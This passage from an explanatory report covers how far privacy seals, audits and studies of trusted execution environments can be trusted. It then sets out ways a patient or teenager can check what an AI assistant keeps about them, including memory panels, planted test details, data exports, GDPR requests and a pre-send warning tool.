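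TRUSTe had also promised more checking than it did. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company skipped its annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times, although it told consumers on its website that it reviewed them every year. In those cases, a parent who clicked on the seal would have seen a valid certificate even though nobody had reviewed the site that year. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000.

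Children's privacy seals have more legal weight. Under the US law on data from children under 13, the FTC can approve "safe harbour" programmes run by private organisations. The FTC treats a company that follows an approved programme's rules as complying with the FTC's own rules. The company usually pays the programme for membership, so the programme has to enforce its rules against its own customers.

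In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free children's apps on Android phones modified to record what the apps sent. Most of the apps appeared to break the children's privacy law, usually through advertising or analytics code written by other companies. Apps with safe-harbour certification were not clearly better than the rest. The researchers described the violations as potential because they could observe data leaving the phone but not what the recipients did with it.

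Supervision under these programmes has also failed. In 2017 TRUSTe, which ran one of them, paid New York State $100,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked children's websites for tracking. According to the FTC, the game company Miniclip kept claiming to belong to another programme for about four years after its membership ended in 2015. In 2021 the FTC removed a programme from its approved list for the first time, after warning the programme's operator, Aristotle International, that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough.

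Since 2025 the FTC's rules have required the programmes to publish lists of their members, so a parent can now check a company's claim to be a member. The list does not show how well the programme checks that company.

The patient is more likely to come across a business certificate. Many software suppliers offer clinics a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on the supplier's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. A "Type 1" report describes the controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A clinic that is told only that a supplier "has SOC 2" should ask which areas the accountant examined and for which months. Unlike its patients, the clinic can refuse to buy until it gets an answer.

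### Do the findings reach users?

Audit results can lose detail before they reach the public. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, although eight remained unresolved. The audit report's executive summary contains a similar error. It lists three flaws affecting the transparency log as resolved, but the detailed results list one of them as unresolved. That flaw is of low severity, but someone who reads only the summary will think it was fixed.

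Three studies have tested how non-experts respond to TEEs, the sealed parts of servers that Private Processing uses. The newest found that a good explanation improves people's understanding but does little to increase their willingness to use the product.

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) collected 36 existing explanations of TEEs and used their common themes to write 12 new ones. Each introduced the TEE in one sentence, then described its protections in technical or plain language. Half also named a specific threat that a TEE prevents. Across two online surveys, 966 participants read about medical research or a smart-home device that would collect their personal data, then answered true-or-false questions about the TEE.

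Plain explanations that named a threat improved understanding most. People generally answered correctly when the explanation or an accompanying Q&A stated the fact, but struggled when they had to work it out. Someone who learns that a company's staff cannot look inside a TEE may therefore not realise that a web search sends words out of it. Even the best explanations had little effect on whether people would use the product or thought their data would be safe.

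An earlier survey, Musale's *Trust TEE?* (2023), found that people were more comfortable overall with smart speakers and cameras sharing data if they had been told how a TEE would protect it. Of the 1,049 American adults surveyed, 539 watched a video about an ordinary device, and the other 510 watched one that also explained the TEE. Each person then rated 48 situations in which a device shared data with the police, the manufacturer, relatives or others. The TEE made a particular difference for devices from small companies, but it did not change people's views about consent, data on other people in the home, or companies keeping data indefinitely.

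In a study of 400 people, *Confidential Computing Transparency* also reports that participants were more comfortable with a system and trusted it more when more of it was open to outside review. This mattered most for data they considered sensitive.

The three results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Musale told participants to imagine they already owned the device and asked whether particular uses of the data were acceptable. McCall and colleagues asked about people who had not yet decided whether to buy a device or join a study. Someone might prefer a speaker with a TEE to one without and still not want either. The 400-person study compared levels of openness, so it measured the effect of outside review more than that of learning what a TEE is.

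McCall and colleagues distinguish general feelings of safety from specific data-sharing conditions, and add that a TEE cannot address every privacy concern. The unchanged views in Musale's survey support this. A patient may understand that engineers can't read the chat and still not want the clinic to keep it for ten years.

All three studies surveyed adults online about invented situations, so we cannot use them to predict what a frightened teenager would type into a real chatbot. Greater comfort can also be misplaced. Before Meta repaired Private Processing, someone could have told users in plain language that the system kept even Meta's staff from reading their messages. Users might have understood this perfectly and felt safer, even though an insider could still have loaded malicious code through a settings file.

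## What can a user find out without expert help?

Users can find out for themselves some of what an assistant has kept about them, which an audit cannot show them. The quickest check takes a minute, and the slowest took one person 16 months. A check can prove that a service kept something, but not that it kept nothing.

### Looking and asking

ChatGPT's memory panel is in its settings, under "Personalization". Gemini users can open a similar summary in their settings or, according to Google, by typing "What do you know about me?" If the panel contains a note about the tablets, the service has kept the fact. If it doesn't, the service may still have kept it, because these panels can omit much of what an assistant can repeat.

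ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, such as an old chat or a saved note that influenced it, but OpenAI warns that this list can be incomplete. The button "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the original, so if ChatGPT stops mentioning the subject, users can't conclude that the original is gone. Notes can also disappear by accident. OpenAI reported on its status page that some users' memories had gone missing and that it later recovered part of them.

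Jarin and colleagues showed that users find out more by asking about one fact, such as "Do you remember which medicines I take?", than by asking a general question. But asking this reveals to the service that the user takes medicines. Someone who has not yet confided anything can test the service more safely with an invented fact.

### Planting a detail

In an ordinary chat, the user mentions something harmless and very hard to guess, for example that a cousin named her tortoise Brigadier Plum. A day later, the user opens a new chat and asks, "What did my cousin name her tortoise?" If the assistant answers "Brigadier Plum", the service kept the detail and gave it to the model.

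A few mistakes can spoil the test. If the user asks, "Did she name it Brigadier Plum?", the assistant may simply agree. It could also guess a common name such as Speedy. And if the detail appears in an e-mail account or file that the assistant can search, the assistant might have found it there.

The test works in only one direction. Suppose a stored detail surfaces on 40% of askings, and each asking is independent of the others. The chance that three askings all miss it is

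0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22%. The user would have to ask six times to bring the chance below 5%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the service had or had not kept the detail should still put the chance at about 18% after three misses.

In practice, the results of repeated questions are probably not independent, because the same software searches the same store each time. Suppose half of all stored details appear in 80% of answers and the other half never appear. The average is still 40%, but a user who asks three times will now miss a stored detail about 50% of the time, and asking a hundred times would hardly help.

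The 40% is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on the product and the question. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to Windows Report. Even at 82.8%, a user who asked only once would miss about one fact in six.

A user can test deletion in the same way, but has to delete the test chats as well, because the assistant's correct answer put the tortoise's name into a new conversation. If the name comes up again two days after deletion, the deletion may just be slow, but after two months delay is a much less likely explanation. The test also works on ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI says do not create memories. If a detail mentioned only in a temporary chat came up in an ordinary one, that would contradict OpenAI's statement.

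Users cannot find out what is in the provider's logs by asking the AI, however many times they ask. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion chatbot that one developer built in three weeks. The app told users, "What happens between you and your companion stays between you," but the developer could read every conversation. A user could have mentioned a detail and checked later whether the companion remembered it, but this test would not have revealed that the developer could read the conversation.

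Other companies can receive a user's chats without any sign of it in the assistant's answers. *Tracking Conversations* recorded the network traffic of chatbot services and found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay visits. None of the three named Microsoft or Clarity as a recipient in its privacy policy, so users could not have learned this by reading the policy.

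### Downloading the account's data

The main services let private users download their data. The table draws on OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* and Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*.

| Service | Where to request it | What it contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, or OpenAI's Privacy Portal | Chats, other account data and a viewer for searching them | It can take 7 days, and the link from a settings request expires after 24 hours |
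| Gemini | Google Takeout, under "My Activity" | Chats, uploads and generated media | The box labelled "Gemini" supplies only Gems, the user's customised versions of Gemini |
| Claude | Settings on the website or desktop app, but not on a phone | Chats, account data and voice recordings | It omits the original uploaded files, and the link may work only once |

The Gemini labels could easily mislead someone. A user who ticks only "Gemini" will receive a download that contains no chats, and might conclude that Google has none.

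A ChatGPT download also lists the conversations a user has shared by link, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*. The downloads that Dash and colleagues studied included a file of the replies each user had rated, which is worth checking because rating a reply can release the chat for training. The researchers had to extract saved memories from technical messages inside the conversation file, which few lay users would think to open. Claude's saved memories may be easier to find, since Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, an outside guide to the file format, describes a separate memory file in one real download from February 2026.

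If a chat that the user deleted months ago appears in the download, the service did not delete it. If the chat is missing, the service has removed it from the account but may still hold a copy elsewhere. For example, a Gemini download would presumably not include the copies Google sent to outside reviewers, which are no longer linked to the account. None of the three companies mentions that the download includes safety flags or a record of which employees opened a chat.

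A download also creates a risk, because it puts months of conversations into one file. OpenAI notifies the user by e-mail or text message when the file is ready. A 14-year-old who shares a computer or an inbox with family could reveal more by downloading the file than the original chat would have revealed.

### Making a legal request

European law gives people a right to more than a copy of their chats. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains that, under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask a company whether it processes their data, why, who receives it and how long the company expects to keep it. The company must respond within one month. California law has a similar "right to know". A user could therefore ask whether staff or software flagged a conversation, and which outside firms received it.

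The data a user receives may be hard to use. *Data Portability Revisited* notes that companies mostly supply it as JSON, a format meant for computers and of little practical value to an ordinary consumer. OpenAI's viewer now reduces this problem for ChatGPT downloads.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one person's attempt to find out what OpenAI had done with their data. On 17 June 2023 they asked the company which categories of their data it had processed, who had received the data, and which data it had used for training. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch regulator in October, which passed the case to Ireland the following April. The Irish regulator wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024, and the company sent a fuller answer three weeks later.

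OpenAI then supplied a copy of the data, the categories, its retention policy and information about who had received the data. The person had asked for recipients by name, but the record does not show clearly whether they got names. OpenAI could not supply everything its training data contained about the person, because it has no index linking that material to individuals. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, and did not find this person's. The sentence about the tablets contains no such identifier, so a user probably could not find out through a request whether that sentence had entered a training set.

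OpenAI may answer faster now, but companies have a mixed record of answering data requests. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, 55% to 93% of businesses responded to GDPR requests. It also cites a study of requests to 109 Android app developers, whose answers left out many types of data they had collected. In a small user study cited in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025), ten people each sent four or five requests. Some of the answers they received were poor, and some did not comply with the law.

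An omission from the reply is therefore weak evidence that the company holds nothing. A written reply is still stronger evidence than a chatbot's answer, because a company that misleads someone who makes a legal request risks a penalty. People who use an assistant without an account may have their requests refused. When researchers identified themselves only by an IP address, every company turned them down because it could not verify who was asking.

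### Asking the clinic or the school

The patient may have no account with the provider, and so no memory panel or download button. Even members of an organisation that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare cannot download their own data and have to ask whoever runs the workspace. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can download their data only if an owner allows it. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* describes a similar arrangement for universities, although members can make a privacy request to OpenAI directly.

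An organisation that provides an AI account can often see more than the user can. Anthropic says the main owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can download the organisation's conversations, except for messages deleted before the download. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the equivalent download for Gemini contains the user's prompts and all three draft replies that Gemini writes to each prompt. Users normally see only one of the drafts, so a school could hold replies that a pupil never read.

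A patient or pupil can ask which staff roles have access to the chats, whether an administrator can download them, and what triggers an alert. They can also ask whether the system records who opens a chat and whether they may see that record. A list of names and dates would come closest to showing who read a chat, provided that it covers the AI provider's staff as well as the clinic's or school's.

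It is better to ask the clinic in writing. A receptionist may repeat the supplier's brochure in good faith, but a written answer from the clinic is a promise that a regulator or court could later hold it to. The clinic may also discover that it does not know the answer, which is useful for the patient to learn before typing anything.

### A warning before the message leaves

Most of these checks come too late, because the service already has the secret. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) studied a tool that works before the message is sent. When a user presses "send", software in the browser holds the message back and highlights personal details in it. A panel then lets the user remove each detail, replace it with a fake one or make it less specific. The panel also has shortcuts for turning off training and memory.

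Ten computer science students at an American university used an imitation of ChatGPT in two sessions, one to four days apart, between March and June 2025. They summarised e-mails, searched contracts and did similar tasks with documents that contained invented personal details. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy. The panel appeared only in the second session.

Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody opened the settings for training or memory. With it, three removed or disguised everything it flagged, five did so for some items, and one sent everything unchanged. The tenth student hardly used the chatbot in either session. Five students used at least one of the two settings, and four began removing details by hand before sending.

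The panel flagged names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers. The researchers left out health and financial details to see whether students would look for them on their own. Only one did. Four others noticed such details, or realised there might be some, and left them in, although a note in the panel warned that its list might be incomplete. A tool like this could give a patient false confidence, since it would not flag "I stopped taking my tablets three weeks ago".

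With only ten participants, these counts show what can happen rather than how often. The panel always came second, so some of the change may be due to practice. Computer science students also probably understand such a tool better than most people, and they may have cared less about invented details than they would about their own. Still, unlike the other checks, the panel can help users keep details such as names from the service, which then cannot leak them. But one student stopped disguising details after turning off training and memory, and so went back to relying on the company's promise.

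### Who else can help?

A 14-year-old who needs help with a setting would usually ask a parent, who may be the person they are hiding the secret from. A parent who controls the memory settings of a linked account is likely to ask why the teenager wants memory turned off.

The teenager could plant the tortoise's name without anyone's help, but this would test only the AI's memory. To test the parental alerts, they would have to invent a crisis, which might frighten their family. The absence of an alert would prove little because the alerts have worked inconsistently in tests.

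The teenager can also ask a librarian, a computing teacher or an older cousin how to find the app's saved memories, without mentioning the tablets. A school counsellor is more used to questions about secrecy and can explain, before the teenager tells them anything, what they would have to report. But if the school chose the assistant, the counsellor works for the organisation whose promise is in doubt.

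The patient has a similar problem with the clinic. Its staff know the product best, but they may have recommended it, and admitting a weakness could embarrass their employer, so even honest staff may give it the benefit of the doubt. A patient advocate, someone who helps patients deal with health services, can put the questions to the clinic and press for a written reply. Some advocates work for the hospital or clinic concerned, so the patient should ask who employs them. A data protection regulator has no stake in the product, but the OpenAI case shows how long that route can take.

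Helpline staff may know nothing about an app's settings, but they can discuss the problem the user was about to type. This may matter more than any of the checks, because a data download can take a week and a legal request a month, while stopping some medicines is dangerous within days. A pharmacist can tell users whether their medicine is one of these, and users don't have to mention the chatbot.
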